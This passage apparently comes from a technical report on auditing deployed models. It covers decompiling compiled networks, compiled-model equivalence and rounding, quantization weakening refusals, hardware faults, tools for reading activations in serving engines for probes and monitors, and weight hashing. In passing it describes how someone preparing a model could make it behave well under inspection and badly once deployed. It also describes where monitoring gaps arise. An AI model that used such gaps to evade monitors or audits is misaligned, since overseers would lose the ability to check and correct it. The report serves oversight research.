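These tests use programs that nobody has tried to disguise. In *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the arithmetic in compiled networks as more complicated but equivalent steps. BTD then recovered only 4.51% of operations on average.

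### What quantization costs

When a compiler quantizes a network, it may build the scaling factors into the program's code. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the program multiplies by 1,868,940,544 and then shifts the result right by 40 bits, dividing it by $2^{40}$. Together, these steps multiply by about 0.0017. An inspector who wants ordinary weights has to find every scaling factor and distinguish it from the network's own multiplications.

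Li and colleagues tried two types of quantization on four image networks. One uses the same scaling factor throughout, which NeuroDeX reads from the code. The other uses different factors for different operations, chosen with sample data to make the quantized network more accurate. Optimization combines these factors with other multiplications, so NeuroDeX recovers each layer's weights only up to an unknown multiple.

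NeuroDeX then learns the multiples from examples. Suppose an inspector has recovered the toy network except for the scale of its first layer. The network must compute $c\,|x_1-x_2|$ for some positive number $c$. If the running program returns 3 for (5, 2), then $c$ is 1, so one example is enough to recover the whole layer. Real networks have more layers and need more examples. NeuroDeX used 5,000 pictures, with the executable's outputs as labels.

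Li and colleagues found that, on average over all eight executables, the rebuilt model's first choice among 1,000 categories matched the executable's 72% of the time (top-1), and the executable's choice was among the rebuilt model's first five 86% of the time (top-5). The results varied widely.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroDeX, one scaling factor | at least 26.4% | at least 40.6% |
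| NeuroDeX, several scaling factors | at least 73.0% | at least 96.4% |
| Training from scratch on the same 5,000 pictures | at most 0.6% | at most 4.4% |

The recovered integers contain a lot of information, since training the same architecture without them achieved almost nothing. The worst results came from two small networks with a single scaling factor. Li and colleagues think networks with fewer weights are more sensitive to small errors in the factor.

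A model that disagrees with the original on more than a quarter of pictures would be a poor substitute in an audit, because a backdoor might be present in only one of them. But some of the disagreement comes from converting the network to floating-point weights. The executable contains all the integers and scaling steps needed to compute its outputs, so a tool that kept the integer arithmetic could in principle match the original more closely.

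### The gap to language models on GPUs

The largest network in NeuroDeX's test has 138 million weights, while a language model with 8 billion, small by current standards, has about 58 times as many. Size may not be the main difficulty, because a transformer repeats the same few operations in every layer. Li and colleagues left out language models partly because they knew of no mature way to compile one into a single standalone program; serving software normally loads the weights separately. They also point out that compilers break attention into many low-level operations, which makes the graph harder to rebuild.

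Decompilation is more useful when an inspector can't find a framework's records in memory, or wants to check that the GPU code does what the source code specifies.

GPU code is harder to read than ordinary machine code, and Liu and colleagues excluded it because the necessary tools did not exist. NVIDIA's own tools can list a kernel's instructions, but the list doesn't show what type of number each value is. Most CPUs keep integers and floating-point numbers in separate registers, which helps identify the type, but NVIDIA's GPUs use the same registers for both. The bytes 00 00 80 3F from the toy network's memory could therefore be the floating-point number 1 or the integer 1,065,353,216, and a program may treat them as one and then the other without converting them.

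*CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) made substantial progress on this problem with a tool that recovers data types from compiled kernels. The tool starts with instructions that reveal a type, such as floating-point addition, and follows their values to work out the types used by other instructions. It then translates the kernel into LLVM IR, a low-level language that records types and works with many existing analysis tools. With type recovery turned off, the share of 229 test programs that ran correctly fell from 100% to 13.1%.

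CuLifter translated all 11,977 kernels in its main test, including kernels from NVIDIA's closed-source libraries for matrix arithmetic and deep learning, and 63 from FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention. The team could check the outputs of 3,584 kernels by running the translations on a CPU, and 96.3% were correct. The whole collection took less than five hours to translate on one processor core. Kohli and colleagues also list PtxDec, a 2025 tool that uses a language model to recover GPU source code from PTX, an intermediate form of GPU code that still includes the types.

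CuLifter works on individual kernels. For a matrix multiplication, it produces a program of loads, multiplications and additions that an inspector can analyze or run. It does not rebuild the model's graph or find its weights, which would require knowing the order in which the kernels ran and the addresses they used. The recording of GPU work that vLLM makes for later replay might supply both, but Zhao and colleagues did not try combining CuLifter with such a recording.

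## Whether the running model is the one that was inspected

A decompiler recovers a model from a deployed program, whereas an auditor usually tests the developer's version before the developer compiles it, quantizes it or loads it into a serving engine. The findings apply to the deployed model only if it is the same as the tested one, and "the same" can mean several things.

### Four senses of "the same model"

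In the simplest sense, the running model is the same as the inspected one if every weight in memory matches the file byte for byte. Chen and colleagues define three other senses for a compiled model. $M(x)$ and $C(x)$ denote the scores that the original and compiled models give an input $x$. A classifier's decision is the category with the highest score, written argmax.

- *Semantic equivalence*: $M(x)=C(x)$ for every input.
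- *Decision equivalence*: $\operatorname{argmax}M(x)=\operatorname{argmax}C(x)$ for every input.
- *Observable decision equivalence*: the decisions match on a limited set of inputs that someone has tried.

Suppose a device sounds an alarm when the toy network's output is greater than 3. Here are three altered versions, each compared with the original.

| Altered version | Same weight bytes | Same output on every input | Same decision on every input | Same decision on (5, 2) and (4, 3) |
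|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units swapped | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU6 instead of ReLU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No ReLU | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The cap in ReLU6 changes some outputs, but 6 is still above 3, so the alarm works as before. Without a ReLU, the output is always zero and the alarm never sounds. A tester who tried only (5, 2) and (4, 3) wouldn't notice, because neither pair should set it off.

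For a real network, an inspector can check the bytes and the decisions on chosen inputs, but can't try every input.

### Weights that vanish during compilation

Compilation often changes the bytes straight away. Chen and colleagues give the example of a network with two operations that together compute

$$\frac{(0.1x+0.3)-0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}}\;\rightarrow\;0.1x+0.2$$

Because all the constants are known at compile time, the compiler does part of the arithmetic before the program runs. It combines 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.2 and drops the division by 1. Engineers call this *folding*. The bias of 0.3 is in the developer's file but not in the compiled program, so someone who searched memory for its four bytes, 9A 99 99 3E, would not find them, even though the right model was running.

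The folded number may also differ slightly from what a person would expect. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 comes to about 0.20000002 because the computer can't store 0.3 or 0.1 exactly. If the compiler uses that result as the new bias, an input of 2 gives 0.40000004, whereas the original sequence of steps gives 0.40000001.

### Why the order of additions matters

These outputs differ because a computer rounds after every step. Around 100 million, the numbers that a 32-bit float can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000:

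$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1$$

In ordinary arithmetic both answers would be 1. A single layer may add thousands of products, and compilers reorder the additions to save time, for instance by having two processor cores each add half the numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the experiment produced 102 different answers, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

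Rounding also limits what a mathematical proof about a network establishes. Algebra shows that the toy network computes $|x_1-x_2|$ for all inputs, but a 32-bit floating-point version given (100,000,000, 1) outputs 100,000,000 instead of 99,999,999. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the theoretical network, which works on real numbers, from the deployed one, which depends on the number format, the hardware and the order of operations. They prove that a guarantee about the theoretical network need not hold for the deployed one. Doing the proof in more precise arithmetic doesn't help unless the deployed network uses that arithmetic too.

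### How often compiled models disagree

Compiling a network usually changes its outputs only slightly. Chen and colleagues compiled three image networks with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), for both a CPU and a GPU, and ran 100 test pictures through each of the 18 combinations. No combination reproduced the original outputs exactly, but the differences were all below one millionth, and every decision matched.

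A hundred pictures is a small sample, though. When the team ran full test sets through six unmodified networks, the original and compiled versions of each agreed on 99.94% to 100% of pictures. At 99.94%, the two versions disagree on about six pictures in 10,000, and a random sample of 100 would include none of those about 94% of the time.

Random pictures are also a poor way to look for disagreements. In a separate study, Chen and colleagues compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. They then adjusted pictures until a model's top two scores were almost tied. For 31 of the 100 models, they found inputs on which the model's decision changed after compilation. The decision still changed at least 80% of the time when they replaced the less important pixels with random values, so the effect did not depend on one exact picture.

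The paper calls these patterns natural backdoor triggers. That is a strong term, since nobody planted them and they only change the output of a model that was nearly tied between two labels. However, the study used one compiler on one type of hardware, and the other 69 models may have such inputs that the search didn't find. Chen and colleagues and Szász and colleagues also show that someone who prepares a model can deliberately exploit such gaps to make it behave well under inspection and badly once deployed.

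### When rounding differences are harmless

It is reasonable to reply that a change in the seventh decimal place doesn't matter. For a single decision, there is a simple way to check. Let $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and suppose that rounding moves each score by at most $\delta$. In the worst case, the top score falls by $\delta$ and the runner-up rises by $\delta$, so the decision can't change if

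$$m>2\delta$$

With $\delta$ at one millionth, a picture that scores 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog" is far from switching to "dog". The toy alarm is less safe because (5, 2) gives exactly 3, and a rounding error that made it 3.0000002 would set the alarm off.

The reply holds for most ordinary inputs and for measures of average performance, which a few changed decisions in 10,000 barely affect. It fails when a claim is meant to cover every input, or when someone is deliberately looking for near ties.

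Near ties are more common in language models because they generate text one token at a time, and each token affects the next. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable token. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City".

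A model can give different answers to the same prompt because of other users' traffic. A serving engine handles requests in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU kernels may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts that process a token can also depend on what else is in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025). When Thinking Machines used kernels that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

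The same model may therefore produce different text on different runs, and an auditor who insisted on identical text could reject the right model. Better methods for confirming a model's identity allow for this variation. Neither birthplace is wrong, which fits a point made in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) that a model that reliably reaches the correct answer tends to reach it even when the text leading there changes. This is less reassuring if the model was already unreliable on that question.

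### Lower precision after testing

Quantization changes the numbers far more than reordering does. Rounding a weight from 0.4973 to 0.50 introduces more than 100,000 times the error of storing it as a 32-bit float. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization generally makes a model less safe, though unevenly. It can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse requests, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness.

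An operator can also leave the weights unchanged and quantize only the key-value cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests this on 320 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Model | Bits in cache | Refused before | Refused after | Original refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |
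| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 37.5% | 36.2% | 10.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 37.5% | 6.6% | 95.8% |

At 4 bits, Mixtral looks slightly safer, with 123 refusals instead of 120. But it complied with 19 of the 120 requests it had originally refused, and it refused 22 that it had originally answered. An auditor who compared only the averages would see almost no change. Checking the weights against the developer's file wouldn't reveal the change either, because the weights are identical in every Mixtral row.

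Gemma barely changed at 4 bits, so a precision that harms one model can be harmless for another. The only way to find out how it affects a particular model is to repeat the safety tests at the precision the operator will use.

### Bugs and updates around the model

Serving software can also run the right weights incorrectly. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which the engines vLLM and SGLang produced worse answers without reporting an error. One vLLM bug lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it. When asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, the model answered $29 in the reference software and $100 in vLLM.

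Rounding causes a minority of these cases. Gu and colleagues identified the causes of 70 resolved bugs, and 19.4% of those causes were purely numerical. The others were mistakes in the engine, the model's definition or settings, or the GPU kernels.

To tell a bug from rounding, Gu and colleagues run the same input through the engine under test and through a trusted reference, and compare the outputs of each component. They compute

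$$R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $X_T$ is the tested engine's output, $X_R$ is the reference's output at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the reference's output at full precision. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose low precision alone puts the reference off by 0.010. If the engine is off by 0.012, the ratio is 1.2, and rounding is a plausible explanation. If the engine is off by 0.3, the ratio is 30, and there is probably a bug. The method needs activations from both systems, so an auditor with black-box access can't use it.

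Even a developer with full access can miss such problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer prompts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, a compiler bug, sometimes made the software overlook the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. Switching debugging tools on or off could make this bug appear or disappear. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

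Behavior can also change when the model and its servers are working as intended. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. An audit that covered only the weights would have missed all three changes.

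The weights can change as well if a model keeps learning after deployment, as the networks in the AiP poisoning experiment did.

### Faults in memory and arithmetic

Hardware faults can alter a model even when nobody has updated it. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines *silent data corruption* as a hardware fault producing an incorrect result without triggering an error signal. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the stray bit flips that engineers had earlier brought under control. Meta doesn't give a time period for either figure, so it is hard to calculate the risk for one machine.

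The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. Take the weight 0.5 in bfloat16:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $1.7\times10^{38}$ |

*GPUHammer* (2025) reports that flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight could reduce an image network's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%, while the fraction-bit flips it tested had a negligible effect. *Unicorn-CIM* (2025) found that accuracy became unstable when about one exponent bit in 100 million was wrong, but that one fraction bit in a thousand could be wrong with no loss of accuracy. Many random flips would therefore do almost nothing, and the worst would break the model so badly that users would notice. An auditor has more reason to worry about flips in between, such as one that doubles a weight.

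Many GPUs protect their memory with *error-correcting codes* (ECC), extra bits that help the hardware detect and repair errors. *RangeGuard* (2026) gives the usual allowance as 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. One common scheme corrects any single wrong bit and detects any two. With three or more wrong bits, it detects about 99.6% of errors. The 16 check bits have 65,536 possible patterns, and 272 of them indicate a single wrong bit. If a larger error produces one of those patterns, the hardware treats it as a single wrong bit and miscorrects the data.

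Field data suggest that errors too large for ECC to correct are rare. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 NVIDIA A40 and A100 GPUs logged 32 double-bit errors, most of them during the testing phase. Memory was over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, not counting memory errors that the hardware failed to contain. A single GPU produced 99% of those uncontained errors. In one case, such errors continued for 17 days before anyone dealt with them.

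ECC doesn't help if it is switched off. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that it is commonly off by default on GPUs with GDDR memory, a type used in many graphics and workstation cards. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* adds that some cloud providers leave it off because it takes up memory and slows the GPU down.

ECC on stored data also does not check the arithmetic. A chip with a manufacturing defect or worn-out parts can read the correct weight and still return the wrong product. Comparing the weights in memory with the audited file would catch a flipped bit in a weight, but not a faulty multiplier. An operator has to run calculations with known answers on the machine to find one. Meta runs such tests on its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance, and runs shorter ones alongside normal work. Some faults appear only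 with particular data, at particular temperatures or after months of use, so a machine that passes during an audit may fail later.

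## Reading internal values while a model serves users

To see what a model is doing with a particular request, someone has to read its activations while the request runs. Knowing which weights the machine has loaded isn't enough. In ordinary PyTorch code, researchers routinely read activations by attaching a *hook*, a short Python function that copies a chosen layer's output each time the layer finishes. In a serving engine, the same hook may never run, or it may copy the wrong numbers.

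### Values that never reach main GPU memory

In a transformer's attention block, each token divides its attention among the tokens before it. The shares, called *attention scores*, add up to 1 for each token. Some monitors use these scores, for instance to detect whether a model attends to instructions hidden in a web page. For a prompt of 16,384 tokens, each attention head produces a table of about 268 million scores, which takes up roughly half a gigabyte in a 16-bit format.

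Serving engines avoid storing this table. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that vLLM and SGLang use FlashAttention-style kernels by default. These kernels process the earlier tokens in blocks, add each block's contribution to a running result, and discard the scores. The final shares depend on a total that is complete only after the last block, so the finished table never exists.

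Blum and colleagues built a variant, FlashInspect, that keeps only the large scores. Suppose a token attends to four earlier tokens with raw weights of 4, 1, 3 and 32, and a monitor is set to record every share of the total weight above 15%. The first block contains the first two tokens, whose shares so far are 80% and 20%, so the kernel keeps both. The second block raises the total to 40. The kernel drops the third token, at 7.5%, and keeps the fourth, at 80%. A final pass recalculates the first two shares as 10% and 2.5% and removes them. A share can only shrink as the total grows, so the kernel never discards one that would end above the threshold. At most six shares can exceed 15%, which limits the memory needed.

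On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 5.2%, while recomputing the scores separately reduced it by 19.9%.

Fusion causes similar trouble outside attention. vLLM compiles models by default, and *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, by Govedič, Zou and colleagues, describes how vLLM fuses operations across layers. As a result, the boundary between two layers in the Python code may not exist in the code that runs.

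Even when a hook runs, it can record the wrong tensor. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes how vLLM's Llama-family layers wait until the next layer to add the MLP's output to the residual stream. Each layer returns two tensors, and the first is the MLP's output alone. If one number in the stream is 10 and the MLP contributes 0.3, a simple hook records 0.3 instead of 10.3. The tensor's shape and format are correct, so they don't reveal the error. *VERS* (2026) describes the same arrangement, and its hook works on the sum of the two tensors.

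### Recorded GPU work

A more basic problem is that the hook isn't called when vLLM replays the CUDA graphs it recorded at startup. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) explains that a replay repeats the recorded operations without launching each kernel separately. The Python code for the individual layers, which would call the hook, doesn't run.

A recording also fixes the shape and address of every tensor. According to *CoRun* (2026), an engine with 31 tokens to process may use a recording made for 32 and pad the last place. The next batch goes into the same buffers, as *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) explains. Someone who reads the right address slightly too late therefore gets another batch's values.

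The operator can turn the recordings off and use *eager mode*, in which the CPU launches each kernel separately and Python hooks work again. Blum and colleagues used two research tools that rely on eager mode, NNsight and TransformerLens, to modify one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% for OrigaMI, which records its own operations as part of the CUDA graph.

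Eager mode slows a model less during prompt processing than during token generation. Engines commonly use CUDA graphs to generate tokens but not to process prompts, as *CoRun* notes, because prompts vary too much in length. Ordinary hooks may therefore cause little slowdown when a monitor examines only the prompt.

### Matching each row to a user and a token

A serving engine combines tokens from many requests into one tensor, with one row per token. It also splits long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate steps. Suppose request A has a 10-token prompt, and the engine has processed the first four tokens. Request B has a 5-token prompt and has already added two generated tokens. In the next step, the engine processes the rest of A's prompt and one more token of B's answer. Counting from zero, the rows are:

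| Rows | Request | Token positions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | A | 4–9 | Prompt |
| 6 | B | 7 | Generated |

One step later, A needs only one row, and B moves from row 6 to row 1. A monitor that kept reading row 6 would get padding or a third user's data. Khatri's tool, Undercurrent, recalculates the mapping at every step from the scheduler's records of which requests are in the batch, how many tokens of each it has already processed, and how many it is processing now. It stops with an error if it finds an unknown request.

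When a model is split across GPUs, a hook can record a partial result or a duplicate. With the toy network split across two GPUs and an input of (2, 7), a hook on the first GPU records 0 if it runs before the GPUs add their results. After the addition, both GPUs hold 5, so hooks on both would record the same value twice.

The volume of data limits how much anyone can save. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate the size of one kind of activation for a 1,500-token answer from a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide:

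$$1{,}500\times8{,}192\times80\times2\text{ bytes}\approx1.97\text{ GB}$$

Saving the outputs of the attention blocks, the MLPs and the whole layers would take about 5.9 GB, for a single answer.

### One activation's path through DMI

A system built for this purpose has to copy the right values quickly and label them correctly. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents one called DMI-Lib, or DMI for short. Suppose an operator wants to record the output of one MLP, 4,096 numbers wide in bfloat16, during the step in the table above.

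1. Before the engine records its CUDA graphs, the operator adds two lines to the model's code to place a *HookPoint* after the MLP. The HookPoint launches a GPU kernel instead of calling back into Python, so the engine records it along with everything else.
2. On each replay, the kernel copies the MLP's output into a reserved area of GPU memory, which DMI fills in a circle and reuses. Seven rows of 4,096 two-byte numbers take up 57,344 bytes, ignoring padding. The model carries on with its original tensor.
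3. The kernel then writes a 64-byte note that the CPU can read cheaply. It gives the position and length of the copied bytes and marks them as ready.
4. A program on the CPU keeps checking for such notes. When enough have accumulated, it copies the data to main memory while the GPU goes on working.
5. The CPU already has a queue of labels, because the engine knew before the step which HookPoints would run and for which requests. DMI pairs the first label in the queue with the first block of bytes, and so on in order. The label gives the shape, number format, requests and token positions, so DMI can identify the last 8,192 bytes as request B's token 7.
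6. DMI sends the labeled values to a database, where a monitor can read them.

The copied bytes have no labels while they are on the GPU. As in the AiP experiments, the values are in GPU memory and the information needed to interpret them is in main memory. DMI's task is much easier than AiP's, though, because it gets the labels from the running engine and doesn't have to search for them.

Yu and colleagues measured how much DMI slows models with 4 to 14 billion weights. With seven HookPoints in every layer, DMI slowed offline processing by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34.0% to 59.8% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. These tests used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is simpler and usually slower than vLLM. In a live-serving test on vLLM, they measured an average slowdown of about 6%.

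DMI slows the model much more if it collects data faster than the GPU-CPU connection can carry it. In the most extreme test, with 325 HookPoints that included full attention tables, processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. The team had to switch to a slower form of attention to get those tables. An operator can set DMI to skip some requests instead, which reduced the slowdown in one test from 692% to 55.8%. This leaves gaps in the monitoring when the system is under the heaviest load.

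Recording a value can also change the model's output slightly. A fused kernel may keep an intermediate result in 32 bits, but a HookPoint in the middle forces the GPU to write it out in 16 bits. When Yu and colleagues checked a small Qwen3 model, most HookPoints left the output bit-for-bit identical, but recording the queries and keys used in attention changed it in bfloat16.

### What the operator has to supply

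DMI and similar tools depend on an operator who has the model's code, knows where each layer is, and can install the tool before serving begins; they don't interpret raw memory. OrigaMI requires someone to mark the capture points by hand for each new architecture. Undercurrent depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, so Khatri limits it to one minor version and makes it stop with an error if a layer returns tensors in an unexpected form.

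An investigator with only a memory image has none of this. The image might include DMI's reserved area and the thousands of recently copied activations in it, but without the queue of labels, the activations would be as hard to identify as any other bytes.

### What different tools can read, and at what cost

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a capture system for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. The company modified SGLang to record the residual stream at one layer, just after the GPUs add their results, so that each copy was complete. The text was written in advance, so the model only had to read it, and the engineers could do without CUDA graphs. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, ten machines can process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, producing about 33 terabytes of compressed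 data, or about 11 kilobytes per token, for one layer. Goodfire needed the data to train a sparse autoencoder, and prewritten text works well for that. The throughput figure doesn't measure the overhead of monitoring the model while it answers users.

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for vLLM, also works on trillion-weight models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, using 16 GPUs. (A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations.) In a separate test on a model with 30 billion weights, recording one layer made vLLM about 20% slower. They caution that they had tuned the plug-in on the same computer cluster they used for the benchmarks.

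IBM's vLLM Hook captures hidden states (a layer's output for each token). It also captures queries and keys, which it can use to recompute the attention scores for selected heads. Yu and colleagues found an early version far too slow for live use because users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) have since redesigned it to keep CUDA graphs by default. Their paper, *vLLM Hook v1*, describes the remaining overhead as small but gives no measurements.

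The table lists each team's own results.

| Tool | What it can read | Largest model with reported results | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI | Most intermediate values, but not fused attention scores | 14 billion weights | 0.4–6.8% offline, about 6% live |
| OrigaMI | Eight places in a layer, including large attention scores | 123 billion | 1.84% on average |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries and keys | None reported | "Small", no figure |
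| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | 1 trillion | About 20%, on a 30-billion-weight model |
| Goodfire's system | Residual stream at one layer | 1 trillion | No comparison with unmodified SGLang |
| Undercurrent | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, final layer | 124 million | Too small to distinguish from noise, on a laptop CPU |

The percentages can't be ranked fairly because the teams used different hardware and workloads, captured different amounts of data, and compared their tools with different baselines. Undercurrent's result is very little evidence about a large deployment, because GPT-2 on a laptop takes about 47 milliseconds per token, which leaves plenty of time for a probe. Khatri makes no claim about Undercurrent's overhead on GPUs. The vLLM version also requires eager mode, and Khatri has validated it only with the model running in a single worker process.

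Reading a model's internal values can take much less time than analyzing them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that copying the values from one layer of a 7-billion-weight model added 0.067% to the processing time for a batch of eight, not counting the probe. Analyzing values with sparse autoencoders takes far longer. In Blum and colleagues' tests, running one on a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. The autoencoders also take up memory that the engine could otherwise use to serve more people at once.

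A monitor that can stop an answer has to finish quickly. Undercurrent can make the model wait for a probe or let the probe run separately. When Khatri deliberately used a slow probe, running it separately skipped about half the activations, while making the model wait for every result cut the model's speed by 53%. In vLLM, stopping a request takes effect only at the next step, so the user may still get at least one more token.

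### When a research copy can stand in

An operator could avoid most of these difficulties by saving each conversation and running it later through a plain copy of the model. The copy can process one request at a time and store complete attention tables without slowing the service for users. It needs to receive the exact tokens from the original conversation, since a copy that writes its own answer may soon diverge from the original.

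A model's internal values can match closely between plain and optimized implementations. Khatri ran two tiny models with random weights in both Hugging Face's library and the optimized vLLM. The residual streams agreed to within one part in a thousand at the first and last layers. The test establishes that the tool reads the right tensor in both systems, but it used 32-bit numbers, and large models normally run at lower precision.

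In bfloat16, values differ between systems even when the weights are identical. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) traces part of the cause to where each system rounds. Suppose one operation produces 1.003 and the next multiplies it by 3. If the first result is stored in memory as bfloat16, it rounds to 1, and the final answer is 3. A fused kernel can keep 1.003 unrounded, multiply it to get 3.009, and then round that to 3.015625.

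Ke and colleagues compared the probabilities that vLLM and Hugging Face's library gave to the same tokens. On three models, vLLM's probabilities were higher by less than 0.1% on average. Individual tokens can differ by more, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. Keeping more precision at three points in the Hugging Face version reduced the gap by only 9% to 26%. The gap disappeared when both sides used the same implementation and kernels whose results don't depend on the batch.

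Gaps this small probably don't matter to a probe that gives a clear yes or no, but they can if they build up. Ke and colleagues trained four models on answers generated by vLLM while using Hugging Face's library to calculate the updates. All four improved at first and then lost accuracy. Matching the rounding more closely prevented the decline.

Larger differences arise if the operator serves a quantized or fine-tuned model and the researcher studies the original. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and tested them on altered versions of the models. Duan measured accuracy as the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as large.

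| Change to the model | Cases with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.8–3.3% |
| Fine-tuning, with or without quantization | 43–54% |

Across all the changes, probes that detect private information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse. Most of the information that the probes no longer detected was still present in the fine-tuned models, but along a different direction. Duan could repair the probes by realigning the activations, without any new labeled examples.

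Even if a probe still works after quantization, finer details may not be preserved. *DECK* (2026) found that the last-layer activations of a 4-bit and a 16-bit copy of Llama 3 8B pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1. But *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) examined individual sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B after 6-bit quantization, and found that 92% of the quarter with the strongest peak activations still behaved much as before, compared with only 5% of the weakest quarter. A researcher following one weak feature in a full-precision copy could easily be wrong about what the served model computes.

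Software mistakes can also cause a mismatch. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) presents interp-engine, a tool for reading and changing activations in vLLM. Its developers compared its results with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several cases where the other tools gave incorrect outputs.

A research copy is least useful when the serving engine itself may be causing the problem. For example, a plain copy handling one conversation at a time would probably not have reproduced the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, so its activations would not have shown what went wrong.

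## Establishing which model is loaded on a machine

A research copy is useful only if it has the same weights as the model on the server. An auditor can test and approve a model, and later check that the same weights are running, without knowing what the weights have learned. But this check won't detect a problem the auditor missed, such as a hidden backdoor, because the approved model and the running model would both have it.

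### Hashes and why they fail to match

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short *digest* of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is the toy network or a model with a trillion weights. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that it is very hard to find two inputs with the same digest, or to work backwards from a digest to an input. An auditor can therefore publish the digest of an approved file without revealing the weights, and anyone who has the file can check it against the digest.

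In practice, changing a single bit produces a completely different digest, so the digest can't be used to tell whether the change was large or small. This is a problem for an inspector who hashes the bytes in memory, because serving software can change them for many legitimate reasons.

| Toy network in memory | Stored numbers |
|---|---|
| Loaded unchanged | 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Hidden units swapped | -1, 1, 1, -1, 1, 1 |
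| Split across two GPUs | 1, -1, 1 on one and -1, 1, 1 on the other |
| Quantized to 8 bits | The same six numbers in 6 bytes instead of 24, plus scaling factors |

Only the first row matches a digest of the original 24 bytes. Even that row doesn't match a digest of the whole safetensors file, because that digest also covers the header. Folding constants during compilation changes the bytes too. An inspector should therefore expect a mismatch even from an honest operator.

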